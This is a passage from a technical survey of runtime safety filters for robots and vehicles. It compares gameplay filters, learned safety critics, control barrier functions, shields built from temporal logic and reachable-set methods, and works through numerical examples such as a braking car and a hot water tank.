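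By the time a result arrives, the robot has left the state in which the match began, so the simulation has to begin with L steps under the policy already in control. The task policy then acts for L steps before the fallback policy takes over.

Suppose the car's computer needs half a second for each match and the car holds its speed of 10 m/s while it waits. The car then travels 5 metres before a decision takes effect. The filter needs 5 + 20.4 = 25.4 metres of clear road to pass the acceleration. Rejecting the acceleration is still safe with the wall 19 metres away, because waiting half a second and then braking takes at most 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres.

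To simulate several steps of the task policy, the filter needs the actions that the policy would choose in states the robot hasn't reached yet. If the task policy is a neural network, the filter can run it inside the simulation. If a human is driving, the filter has to predict the driver's next few actions or assume that the current one continues.

### The argument for a single match

In principle, a worst-case filter has to consider every disturbance that D allows. The adversary for the four-legged robots chooses six numbers at each step, three for the force and three for the point where it acts. Over 300 steps that is 1,800 numbers, and no computer could try every combination while the robot walks. Nguyen and colleagues run only one match because a strategy that wins against the worst opponent also wins against all others. In the car example, if the car stops in time when braking at 4 m/s²,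 it also stops in time at 5 or 6 m/s², so the filter only needs to simulate the weakest braking.

This holds only if the adversary finds the worst disturbance for the given state and action. Suppose it picks a braking deceleration of 4.5 m/s² when the brakes can be as weak as 4 m/s². The simulated car then stops after 18.7 metres, 30 centimetres short of the wall, so the filter lets the car accelerate. This is a false-safe error, and if the real brakes deliver only 4 m/s², the car will crash. The first step of a match is especially prone to such errors because its action comes from a task policy that the adversary may never have been trained against. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and advise against relying on the filter alone in systems where a failure would be catastrophic.

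The case for simulation is stronger on the robot's side of the match. Hsu and colleagues called the learned fallback policy in the *ISAACS* study an "untrusted oracle". A filter can use the policy's actions without assuming that they work, because the simulation tests them first. The same policy will control the real robot if the filter intervenes, so the filter doesn't have to predict how a different controller would try to keep the robot safe. If the policy has learned a bad habit, such as stepping into a push from the left, the simulated robot will have it too, and the match will show whether it leads to a fall. If the simulator is accurate, the only remaining uncertainty is in the choice of disturbances.

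Each time the filter overrides the task policy, it can log the simulated future that led to the decision. For the car, this would be a crash at 3.3 m/s with brakes that deliver 4 m/s². Engineers can then decide whether they want the car to guard against such a crash. If they do, the override was correct. If their service records show that the brakes never deliver less than 4.5 m/s², they can narrow D accordingly, and the filter will pass the same acceleration next time.

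"Worst case" means the worst disturbance in a set D that people have chosen, so a filter that guards against irrelevant events has the wrong D. Nguyen and colleagues give this answer to the objection that worst-case filters are too cautious to be useful.

Nguyen and colleagues also appeal to established engineering practice. Authorities expect a lift certified for 300 kilograms to carry every load up to that limit, not just 95 per cent of them, and a bridge certified for magnitude 8 to survive every earthquake up to that magnitude, not just 99 per cent. They treat any collapse within those limits as a serious breach. Nguyen and colleagues think robots that could injure people should meet the same standard. A robot designed for pushes of up to 50 newtons would then have to withstand all of them, including one that catches it at the worst moment of its stride.

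*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) contrasts this standard with a common one in machine learning, which limits the expected total penalty for failures. A policy can meet such a limit and still fail catastrophically on rare occasions. In the paper's approach, the task policy maximizes its average reward, while the filter rules out failure under every disturbance in the domain. A delivery robot could plan its route for typical traffic, but it would still have to be able to stop for the worst driver that D allows.

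The comparison with lifts supports using a worst-case standard more than it supports checking that standard with a simulated adversary. A cable that holds 300 kilograms will also hold 200, so inspectors know that the heaviest load is the worst and can test the lift with it. For a walking robot, a moderate push as a foot leaves the ground may be more dangerous than a strong one a moment later, so nobody knows the worst sequence of pushes in advance. The adversary has to search for that sequence and may miss it, which makes surviving its best attempt less conclusive than passing the lift's load test.

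### When a predicted failure is proof

Nguyen and colleagues make a stronger claim about matches that end in failure. They say such a match proves that some disturbance within the operational design domain will make the robot fail unless the filter intervenes immediately. If so, the filter never raises a false alarm, even if its adversary is far from perfect.

The core of the argument is sound. Every disturbance in the match belongs to D, so a simulated fall is an example of an allowed sequence that defeats the proposed action and the fallback policy after it. One example is enough, so the adversary need not have found the worst disturbance. In the car example, any braking strength below 4.4 m/s² leads to a crash, so the adversary can show that the action fails by picking either 4.3 m/s² or 4 m/s². A match that ends in the target set proves much less, because a better adversary might have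 won it.

The proof concerns a possible outcome that usually won't occur. The override was correct by the worst-case standard, because the designers required the car to cope with brakes as weak as 4 m/s². A passenger might still call it a false alarm, since with the expected brakes the car could have accelerated and stopped in time.

The example also depends on the accuracy of the model behind it. The match starts from an estimate of the robot's state, so if the estimate is wrong, the simulated fall starts from a state the robot was never in. The simulator for the four-legged robots assumes flat ground, and the filter doesn't use cameras, so the match takes place on flat ground even when the robot is on a slope. D can also be unrealistic, because it limits the size of each push but not how quickly the push may change. A logged future could therefore contain a 50-newton force that reverses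 direction every hundredth of a second. Such a match proves something about the declared domain but little about the pushes a robot will meet in practice.

The match also tests only one way of staying safe. If there were a free lane beside the wall, the car might be able to accelerate and then steer into that lane. With a fallback policy that only brakes, the simulated car would still hit the wall. The match would show that accelerating and then braking can fail, but it wouldn't show that accelerating makes a crash unavoidable.

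A filter that judges an action by whether a backup manoeuvre would work can also intervene when the task policy could have continued safely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a general weakness of such filters. In one of the paper's simulations, a car follows a clear motorway lane while another vehicle drives in the next lane. The backup policy moves the car to an empty lane on the far side of that vehicle. Model predictive shielding tests what would happen if the car began this manoeuvre almost immediately. When the test fails, the filter starts the lane change, although driving straight on would have been safe.

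A filter called gatekeeper avoids this by testing many possible moments for switching to the backup policy. It lets the task policy continue if at least one of them works. Over five trials of the motorway scenario, it left the task policy in control for the whole drive, against 67.5 per cent of the time with model predictive shielding. In another scenario, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway swept through repeatedly. With model predictive shielding, the robot kept retreating into a side pocket and never reached its goal. With gatekeeper, it hid once, let the obstacle pass and reached the goal. The task policy was in control for 87.5 per cent of the steps with gatekeeper, against 55.3 per cent with model predictive shielding.

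These simulations had no adversary, but the gameplay filter can have the same problem because it also switches to the fallback policy at a fixed moment, after one step or after L steps. The task policy might have brought the robot to safety by itself, so a simulated fall doesn't prove that the robot will fall unless the filter intervenes. The filter still has a reason to reject the action, because its guarantee depends on the fallback policy being able to take over at any check, and the match has shown that it might not be able to after this action.

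Finally, the claim covers only matches that end in the failure set. Suppose the wall is 100 metres away, the horizon is three seconds, and the car again proposes to accelerate from 10 to 11 m/s. With the weakest brakes, it then needs 2.75 seconds to stop, or 3.25 seconds including the acceleration. The car is still rolling at 1 m/s when the match ends, so the filter rejects the acceleration, although the car would have stopped with almost 80 metres to spare. Even on an empty road, this filter would never let the car go faster than 10 m/s. It would brake just as it does for a car about to hit the wall, even though the log would show no crash and a car that had almost stopped.

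## Deciding by a learned safety critic

The gameplay filter may have to simulate 300 steps to judge one action, while a safety critic estimates in a single evaluation how safe the future is after that action. The simulation, or the trial and error on a real robot, takes place during training. At runtime, the filter only has to compare the critic's estimate with a threshold.

Learned safety critics come from two lines of research and estimate different quantities in each. In safe reinforcement learning, which aims to keep a robot from damaging itself while it learns a task, the critic usually estimates the risk of a future failure. A reachability critic, such as the one in ISAACS, estimates the smallest safety margin that will occur.

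### Estimating the risk of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, train their critic with a failure signal c(x), which is 1 if the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. They chose it because it is easy to tell that a robot has fallen over or dropped an object, but hard to specify in advance which states lead there. A failure ends the run. For each recorded step from x to x', the critic's training target is

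y = c(x) + (1 − c(x)) γ Q(x', u')

where u' is the action that the robot's policy takes in x'. In a failed state the target is 1. Everywhere else it is the prediction for the next step, reduced by the factor γ. Repeated updates carry the 1 backward, so a crash that is certain to happen in k steps gets the value γᵏ. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability of ever failing.

With a smaller γ, the value mixes how likely a failure is with how soon it will come, as *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) points out for a similar critic. If γ = 0.9, a certain crash in 30 steps has the value 0.9³⁰, or about 0.042. A 5 per cent chance of crashing at the next step, with no danger afterwards, has the value 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, so the critic would rate the certain crash as slightly safer.

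The prediction also depends on the policy that supplies u'. Early in training the robot acts almost at random, so even a cautious action may be followed by a fall. A critic trained on all of this data would be too pessimistic. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore train the critic on runs in which it already restricts the policy to actions with Q(x, u) ≤ ε.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, use the same target but intervene differently. When Q exceeds ε, a separate recovery policy, trained to lower Q, takes over. They first train the critic on recorded failures, so the robot doesn't have to cause all of them itself. The critic can also learn from camera images. In simulation, the method's ratio of task successes to failures was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. In an obstacle-avoidance task on a physical robot, it was 3 times as high.

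A critic is most likely to be wrong about actions that the robot has rarely tried. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deal with this by biasing the estimates toward caution. They add a term to the critic's loss:

α × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the current policy's actions)

Minimizing this term raises the predicted risk of actions the policy now favours and lowers it for actions whose outcomes are already in the data. If the policy keeps to familiar actions, the two effects nearly cancel. Before each step, the robot samples up to 100 actions from its policy and takes the first whose predicted risk is low enough. If none is, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk. In five simulated tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods. Bharadhwaj and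 colleagues acknowledge that it can't cut the rate to zero when the robot learns purely from its own experience, because the critic needs examples of failure to learn what failure is.

### Estimating the smallest margin

A reachability critic learns from the margin function g(x), which measures how close the robot is to failure at every step, even if the robot never fails. The critic uses the discounted training target from ISAACS, which mixes some of the margin with the smaller of the margin and the critic's next prediction. *λ-Reachability* (2026) credits this discounted form to a 2019 paper by Fisac and colleagues, and notes that the discount factor γ can be read as the probability that the run continues after each step.

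The next prediction assumes that the fallback policy is in control, so the critic estimates what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then did its best to stay safe. The risk critic of Srinivasan and colleagues instead estimates what would happen if the robot continued its task with the filter running. If that filter sometimes reacts too late, the critic counts the resulting crashes as risk, even in states where a good fallback policy could have prevented them.

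Taking a minimum can also rank futures differently from adding up penalties. Suppose a designer discourages near misses by giving a car a penalty of 1 minus its margin in metres at every step where the margin is below one metre. In one future, the car drives along a wall, 30 centimetres away from it. In the other, it stays a metre away from everything except at one step, when it hits a post.

| Future | Margin at each step (m) | Sum of costs | Smallest margin (m) |
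|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Into the post | 1.0, 1.0, −0.5, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Summing ranks the future with the crash higher, because four comfortable steps outweigh one collision, while taking the minimum ranks the future with the wall higher. A critic trained on the failure signal c(x) avoids the sum's mistake, because the signal penalizes only failure, and failure ends the run. But if neither car will ever crash, the critic gives the same value, 0, to a car that will pass ten centimetres from the post and one that will pass ten metres from it.

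Discounting can make an unsafe state look safe to a reachability critic. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) explains that some discounted formulations make learning converge by changing what the value means. It proposes an update that converges while keeping the boundary between positive and negative values in the right place. In its numerical experiments, that boundary matched the one from conventional reachability calculations.

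### What the threshold does

With a reachability critic, the filter intervenes when Q(x, u) < ε. If the critic were exact, ε = 0 would give the perfect filter. A positive ε makes the filter stricter, which compensates for some of the critic's errors. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which describes critics that work from images, leaves this threshold to the user.

In the braking-car example, the car is 19 metres from the wall and would need 20.4 metres to accelerate and then stop with the weakest brakes. The true worst-case margin is therefore −1.4 metres. A critic that is 1.5 metres too optimistic outputs 0.1, so a filter with ε = 0 lets the car accelerate. The filter can't detect the mistake because it never calculates where the car would stop.

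Any ε above 0.1 would have prevented this, but the designer doesn't know the size of the error in advance. Covering errors of up to 1.5 metres in every state requires an ε of 1.5, which makes the filter intervene unnecessarily in some states where the critic is accurate. Suppose the car is 18.5 metres from the wall and the task policy proposes to hold its speed for half a second. Even with the weakest brakes, the car would stop within 17.5 metres, a metre short of the wall. An accurate critic outputs 1.0, but the filter brakes because 1.0 is below ε. Raising ε reduces false-safe errors, but it tightens the test equally in every state, although the critic's errors vary.

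With a risk critic, the signs are reversed, so the filter intervenes when Q(x, u) > ε and a lower ε is stricter. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that with γ = 1 and ε = 0, the problem becomes robust control, in which the robot may take no risk of failure. When γ is below 1, ε also determines how early the filter reacts. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it responds to a crash that is certain to happen only within the last 21 steps, since 0.9²² is about 0.098. With γ = 0.99 and the same ε, it would respond 229 steps ahead.

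Bharadhwaj and colleagues adjust ε during training, setting it to (1 − γ)(χ − v), where χ is the failure rate they accept and v is the rate in the previous round. If χ is 10 per cent, v is 4 per cent and γ is 0.99, then ε = 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.0006. When v exceeds χ, ε becomes negative. No probability can be negative, so the robot falls back on the least risky action it has sampled.

### The robust Q-CBF

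All these threshold rules sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. Oh and colleagues use a reachability critic to find the smallest correction that keeps the robot safe. Their method, the robust Q-CBF, builds on control barrier functions (CBFs). A CBF is zero or positive inside a safe set, and the filter limits how fast its value may fall as the machine approaches the edge. There is no general recipe for constructing one. Oh and colleagues prove that the value V from the Isaacs equation is a valid CBF, and that it protects the whole of Ω, while most robust CBFs protect only part of it. At every step, their filter solves this problem:

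choose the u closest to the task policy's action, subject to min over d of Q(x, u, d) ≥ β(V(x))

Here Q(x, u, d) is the smaller of the current margin and the value of the next state. The function β is zero at zero, increases with its input and never exceeds that input. With β(r) = 0.8r, for example, the value may fall by at most a fifth in one step.

Inside Ω, this problem always has a solution, because the best fallback action has a worst-case Q of V(x), which is at least β(V(x)). Any acceptable action keeps the next value at or above β(V(x)), so the robot never leaves Ω.

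A numerical example shows why the corrections are smooth. Suppose V is 0.5 and every action of the task policy would lower it by 0.2. A filter with a simple switch lets the value fall to 0.3 and then to 0.1. The next action would take it to −0.1, so the filter replaces that action completely. Once the value has recovered, the task policy regains control and starts lowering it again. With β(r) = 0.8r, the Q-CBF changes the first action just enough to limit the fall to 0.1. The value is then 0.4, and the next two permitted falls are 0.08 and 0.064. The correction grows a little at each step, and the value approaches zero without crossing it.

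The Q-CBF is smoother because it starts earlier. In this example, it begins to correct the task policy as soon as V drops below 1, while the switch doesn't act until V is below 0.2. Raising β toward its upper limit makes the filter start even earlier.

The learned adversary plays against the fallback policy while the critic trains. At runtime, the version that also receives the action replaces the search for the minimum over d. It supplies only one disturbance, whereas the adversary in the gameplay filter chooses one at every step of the match. The critic's estimate replaces simulation of the later steps, so even a perfect adversary can't correct an error in that estimate.

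Oh and colleagues checked the learned safe set on a simulated pendulum that fails when it leans more than 60 degrees from upright. The pendulum has only two state variables, so they could compute Ω on a grid. The learned set covered nearly all of Ω, and much more of it than a hand-derived CBF did. They then started 20 runs close to the edge of the learned set, with disturbances computed to be the worst for this filter, and the pendulum never failed. This is good evidence for a two-variable system, but nobody can make the same comparison for a robot with 36 variables.

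### The case for using a critic

The best argument for critics is that they need no simulator at runtime. Nguyen and colleagues had to run their matches on a separate computer and keep each decision for ten steps. A small critic network can run on the robot and return a value within the same control cycle. This speed also makes smooth filtering practical, because comparing 16 candidate actions takes 16 critic evaluations, whereas a gameplay filter would have to simulate 16 matches.

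Critics also suit black-box systems, whose equations are not available. Wang and colleagues call reachability critics trained by reinforcement learning the natural choice for such systems. The gameplay filter can also work with a black-box simulator, but it must run the simulator faster than real time during operation. For a robot that pushes soft objects and sees them only through a camera, engineers may have plenty of recordings but no simulator that is both fast and accurate enough.

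Training the critic still requires experience of failures and, if it is to learn the worst case, control over the disturbances. Both are easy to arrange in a simulator but hard on a physical robot. The trained critic is also an approximation without a formal guarantee, as Nguyen and colleagues point out. Oh and colleagues suggest checking the critic after training, either by statistical calibration or with gameplay rollouts at runtime.

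### Learning the correction itself

Searching for the closest acceptable action gets harder as the number of joints grows. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, train a second network to output the corrected action directly. Their critic predicts peak harm, so its sign is reversed and an action is acceptable when Q(x, u) + δ ≤ 0, where δ is a small margin. For a proposed action ũ and a corrected action u, the filter network minimizes

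‖u − ũ‖² + λ max{ 0, Q(x, u) + δ }

The first term keeps the correction small and the second penalizes predicted harm. The weight λ grows during training until the harm penalty dominates. On a simulated driving task, the network kept the car safe in every test run. A search over 1,025 sampled actions with the same critic took 18 times as long and kept the car safe in about 97 per cent of runs.

The same formula covers situations in which no action is safe. A filter that requires an acceptable action cannot choose one there, but this network moves toward the action with the least predicted harm. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas representing people. Falling over did not count as a failure. The robot learned to respond to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from the person. It stayed out of the area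 in 85.5 per cent of these trials, compared with 21.5 per cent without a filter.

Much of that gain doesn't depend on a learned critic. A conventional CBF that treats the humanoid as a single moving point achieved 84.5 per cent, and the robot performed its task better. FAITH's advantage was clearer when the robot walked without being pushed. In that case, it matched the highest safety rate, 99.95 per cent, and kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's reward, compared with at most 90 per cent for the equally safe CBF settings.

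FAITH also trains the task policy with the filter in place, so the policy learns which proposals the filter will change. Training without the filter cut the reward on the driving task by more than half. Zhang and colleagues normally train the critic on data that includes some runs under the backup policy, their name for the fallback policy. When they left these runs out on a simple braking problem, the average safety rate dropped from 100 to 84 per cent, with large differences between training runs.

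Chuang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters*, go further and train a filter without any reachability critic. Their robot hand has 16 joints and has to turn and shift objects such as a knife or a wineglass into given positions without dropping them. The filter adds a correction δ to the task policy's action. Until the object falls, it earns this reward at every step:

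1 / (1 + w ‖δ‖² / 16)

A step without correction gets a reward of 1. With w = 2, shifting every joint's command by half the permitted maximum lowers the reward to 0.67. With w = 0, corrections don't reduce the reward. The network receives w as an input, so operators can make the filter more or less cautious without retraining.

Chuang and colleagues tested the filter on the physical hand with 4,800 target positions, half of them with the filter on. When a motion-capture system tracked the object, the filter reduced drops from 16 to 4, but the share of targets reached fell from 95.2 to 91.5 per cent. With only a camera on the wrist, drops fell from 88 to 46, and the share of targets reached fell from 71.8 to 66.7 per cent.

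They also trained a reachability critic for comparison and tested it in simulation with a rubber duck. This critic predicts a range of possible margins, and the filter uses the average of the worst ones, which makes the filter more cautious.

| Filter | Targets with a drop (%) | Targets reached (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | 92.1 |
| Learned correction | 4.5 | 91.3 |
| Critic, closest acceptable action | 4.8 | 82.0 |
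| Critic, switch to fallback | 8.2 | 79.3 |

The results support smooth correction over switching, but they also show that using a critic to prevent drops can greatly reduce task performance. One reason may be that the reachability critic has to run on the real hand, so it received only the noisy measurements available there, while the correction network's critic is needed only in training and received the exact simulated state. The two methods also used different learning algorithms, and the comparison covers a single object.

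Neither FAITH nor the in-hand filter uses a critic while the robot is operating. The corrected action goes to the motors without a further check, and engineers have no predicted margin or simulated crash to examine after an intervention.

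## Shields and reachable sets that cover every disturbance

Filters based on proof approve an action only after a calculation that covers every disturbance in D, whereas a critic or a simulated match can approve an action that would lead to a crash under some disturbance in D.

### From written rules to a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, obtain such a proof by solving a finite game before the machine starts. The resulting filter is called a shield. One example is a 100-litre hot water tank. A learning program controls the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy. The open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and users draw between 0 and 1. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

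The engineers first write these rules in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step" and X means "at the next step", with one step per second:

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)

G((open ∧ X closed) → (XX closed ∧ XXX closed))

The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed one second later to stay closed for the two seconds after that. A matching formula sets the same rule for a valve that opens.

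A program then translates the formulas into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the level and the valve command each second and enters an error state as soon as a rule is broken. The automaton has to track how long ago the valve moved, which the water level alone doesn't show. A second automaton describes the tank, listing which levels can follow from each level and valve position. It leaves out the heater, which doesn't affect safety.

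Combining the two automata gives a game with 602 states, in which the environment picks the next level and the controller picks the valve command. The program solves the game by working backward from the error state. It marks a state as lost if the environment can force the game from there into a lost state, and repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region. The shield allows a command only if it leads to the winning region for every level that could come next.

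For the tank, this calculation can be done by hand. In the worst case, the tank gains 2 litres per second when the valve is open and loses 1 litre per second when it is closed.

| Seconds the valve must still stay in position | Highest safe level if open (litres) | Lowest safe level if closed (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 |
| 1 | 97 | 2 |
| 2 | 95 | 3 |
| 3 | 93 | 4 |

After opening or closing the valve, the controller must wait three seconds before changing it again, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres and closing it when the tank holds less than 4. At 94 litres, opening the valve would usually do no harm, because someone would probably draw water. But if nobody did, the tank could reach 100 litres before the controller was allowed to close the valve.

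Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield never lets the system break a rule, provided the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also prove that the shield blocks a command only if there is an environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which the command could lead to a violation whatever the learner did next. If a faulty pump delivers 3 litres per second, the proof no longer applies, because the game counts any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller.

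Computing the tank's shield took less than a second. For a simulated car driving round a block, the shield needed information only about which sides of the car were close to a wall. Computing it took two seconds, and the shielded car never crashed while it learned.

Such coarse models work when an action's safety depends on only a few facts. Whether a walking robot can still catch itself depends on the angles and speeds of all its joints, and a finite model of these grows as quickly as the grids used to solve the Isaacs equation. Shields are also hard to set up. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes their limited use to a lack of software, which means that users must build the models themselves and need expertise in formal methods. The paper extends the tool Tempest to work with standard reinforcement learning programs.

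*Follow the STARs* (2025) extends the rules a shield can enforce to include ω-regular specifications, which can also require something to keep happening, such as a robot returning to its charger.

### Keeping a backup plan available

A shield settles in advance what to do in every state of its model. A predictive safety filter considers only the state the machine is in now. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter solve an optimization problem at every step. It searches for a plan of N actions u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1} that solves

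minimize ‖u₀ − proposed action‖

subject to two conditions: every planned state and action must respect the limits, and the last state must lie in the target set. If the proposed action can begin such a plan, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the filter applies the closest action that can.

If the optimizer finds no plan of length N at the next step, the machine can follow the remaining N − 1 actions of the previous plan, which still end in the target set. If the search keeps failing, the machine finishes the old plan and the target set's controller takes over. With an exact model, one initial plan is therefore enough to keep the machine safe forever. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) points out that the target set can be small and simple, because planning extends the region in which the filter can certify safety.

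Real machines drift away from their plans. Wabersich and Zeilinger allow for this by tightening the limits for later steps of the plan. At step i, the limits shrink by the fraction

εᵢ = ε (1 − √ρⁱ) / (1 − √ρ)

ε is the allowance for one step, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, describes how slowly feedback removes a deviation. The simulated pendulum example uses ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. The limits are 2 per cent tighter after one step and 38 per cent tighter after 20 steps, the length of the plans. By step 58 the limits would shrink to nothing, so no plan of that length could pass. A longer plan gives the machine more time to reach the target set, but errors also have more time to build up.

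They prove that for any allowance ε, the filter keeps the machine safe with the chosen probability if a plan exists at the start and the model error is small enough. The theorem doesn't give a bound on that error, and they set the pendulum's allowance by repeated simulation. The pendulum learned to swing upright in eight attempts without exceeding its angle limits.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model assumptions can make such a filter fail. They add a second optimization problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back toward states where the original problem has one. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) instead changes the filter's target. The filter looks for a safe path that fits the learned driver's whole distribution of plans,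 which may include passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

Solving an optimization problem at every step can be too slow for strongly nonlinear machines. Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, replaces the optimization with a simulation of a fixed backup policy. This simulation is a reach-avoid test without disturbances, and its running time grows linearly with the number of simulated steps.

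Bastani builds the backup policy from two controllers. A neural network brings the machine close to a resting position, and a linear feedback controller keeps it there. Bastani uses an algebraic method to compute the target set, a region around the resting position in which the linear controller provably works.

Bastani tested this on a simulated cart balancing a pole. A task policy trained on 200-step runs kept the pole within its limits in runs of that length, but in 1,000-step runs the pole spent almost all its time outside them. With the shield, the pole stayed within its limits at both lengths. Without the recovery network, the cart was still safe but could barely move, because it could never leave the target set.

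The proof assumes accurate perception and a known model without random disturbances. The algebraic method also needs a polynomial model. The cart's equations are not polynomial, so Bastani used an approximation and concedes that the theoretical guarantee doesn't hold in such cases.

*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) notes that safety generally can't be guaranteed when motion is random. For example, no drone can be guaranteed safe if gusts of wind can be arbitrarily strong. Bounding the disturbances makes a guarantee possible, but simulating a single future can't provide it.

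### A tube around the simulated path

Hsu and colleagues therefore designed the *ISAACS* filter to enclose all the futures that D allows. This check, called the robust rollout, uses the learned fallback policy but not the adversary. The filter first simulates a reference path without disturbances. On this path, the robot takes the proposed action for one step and then follows the fallback policy for H steps.

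Disturbances will push the real robot off this path, and nobody has proved that the neural network would bring it back. The filter therefore computes a linear tracking controller, which adds a correction K δx to the planned action when the robot deviates from the path by δx. The matrix K comes from the linear quadratic regulator, a standard method that balances the size of the deviation against the effort of correcting it.

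Let R be a set that contains every deviation possible at one step. The set for the next step is

R' = AR ⊕ BD ⊕ E

The matrix A maps a deviation to its value one step later under the tracking controller, and B maps a disturbance to its effect on the state. The set E encloses the error from treating the robot as linear near the path. The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum, which contains every result of adding one element from each set. The possible deviations at the next step are therefore the current ones carried forward, plus any effect of a disturbance and any error from the linear approximation.

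In one dimension, suppose the robot can be up to 10 centimetres off the path. The tracking controller reduces any deviation to 80 per cent of its size at each step, disturbances can add 5 centimetres, and the approximation error is at most 1 centimetre. The new bound is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14 centimetres. Over repeated steps, the bound approaches 30 centimetres, where the correction balances the additions. Without tracking, A would be 1 and the bound would grow by 6 centimetres at every step, reaching 3.1 metres after 50 steps.

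With several variables, the filter represents these sets as zonotopes. A zonotope consists of all points

c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ, with every λ between −1 and 1

where c is its centre and the vectors g₁ to gₘ span its shape. In a plane, two such vectors in different directions give a parallelogram, and further directions add pairs of parallel sides. To apply A, the computer multiplies each vector by A. To add two zonotopes, it adds the centres and joins the two lists of vectors. It never has to divide the space into cells, which is why *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends zonotopes for systems with many variables.

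The sets form a tube around the reference path. The proposed action passes if the tube, widened by the robot's outline, misses the failure set at every step and the tracking controller never requires more than the motors can deliver. If the check fails, the robot uses the tracking controller from the last plan that passed. It doesn't use the fallback network directly, because the tube encloses the robot's motion only when the robot tracks the path.

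Hsu and colleagues prove that, with this filter, if the fallback policy passes the check in the starting state, the robot stays out of the failure set for at least H + 1 steps under every sequence of disturbances in D. The proof uses the fact that a passed check supplies a tube that avoids the failure set and will contain the robot for the next H + 1 steps. If every later check fails, the tracking controller keeps the robot inside this tube. If a later check passes, the robot gets a new tube and the count starts again.

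After H + 1 steps without a new approval, the tube ends and the robot runs on the fallback network alone, with no guarantee. The theorem extends to infinite time only if, at some step, the tube lies entirely inside a target set where a known controller can withstand every disturbance in D. This condition is stricter than the gameplay filter's, which requires only one simulated path to enter the target set.

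The theorem also requires E to enclose the whole approximation error. In their experiments, Hsu and colleagues enlarged the disturbance limits by 5 per cent instead of computing a bound on that error. Their simulated car never failed when the filter looked 50 steps ahead, but the theorem covers those runs only if the extra 5 per cent was enough to enclose the error.

### What a loose bound does to the braking car

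A bound that is certain to be large enough is usually larger than necessary. In the braking example, when the car is 19 metres from the wall, it can safely hold its speed of 10 m/s for another half-second, because even with the weakest brakes it would stop within 17.5 metres of that point.

Suppose the weakest braking is 4 m/s², but the filter can prove only that it is at least 3.5 m/s². The predicted braking distance grows from 12.5 metres to 100/7, or 14.3 metres, and the total to 19.3 metres. The filter brakes, although no disturbance in D could have made the car hit the wall. A filter that simulated a perfect adversary would have let the car continue.

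Part of the slack in the robust rollout comes from E, which has to cover the largest approximation error. The sum also allows the worst disturbance and the worst error to occur together at every step, even if they never could. The excess carries over from step to step, so a longer horizon can produce a much wider tube.

The robust rollout's approvals are more reliable than the gameplay filter's because they hold for every disturbance in D. Its rejections are less reliable, since the tube may overlap the failure set only at states the robot can never reach. An engineer reviewing such a rejection has only an overly wide tube to examine, whereas the gameplay filter's rejections can rest on a simulated crash.

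Both depend on D and on the model, so neither can rule out a crash if the brakes overheat and deliver only 3 m/s².

### Shields for environments with unknown behaviour

A shield needs a model of the environment before the machine starts, but in reinforcement learning the environment's behaviour is usually unknown. A single estimate from data can miss a real risk. If a command causes no failures in 100 trials, its estimated failure rate is zero, but a command that fails 3 per cent of the time would also have no failures in about one of every 20 such sets of trials. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that shields built on single estimates can violate safety.

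Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each estimated probability with a set that contains the true value with high confidence. An imaginary adversary then picks the most harmful probabilities from these sets. Because the model is finite, the program can calculate the adversary's best choice directly, without training. They prove that their shield allows exactly the policies that meet the required safety level whatever the adversary chooses. As more data arrive, the sets shrink and the shield becomes less strict.

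Recovery-based shields judge an action by whether a backup policy could keep the system safe afterwards. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, combine this with the automata of classical shielding, so the rules can refer to the past. In one of their tests, a submarine in a video game had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The automaton counts the steps, and the backup policy learns to make a violation as unlikely as possible. At step t, the task policy's action passes if

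probability of ever breaking a rule, after this action and then the backup policy < εₜ

The budgets εₜ must sum to at most ε, the total risk the designer accepts. For runs without a fixed end, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest εₜ = 6ε / (π²(t + 1)²). With ε at 5 per cent, the budget falls from about 3 per cent at the first step to 0.03 per cent at the tenth, so the shield soon becomes very strict.

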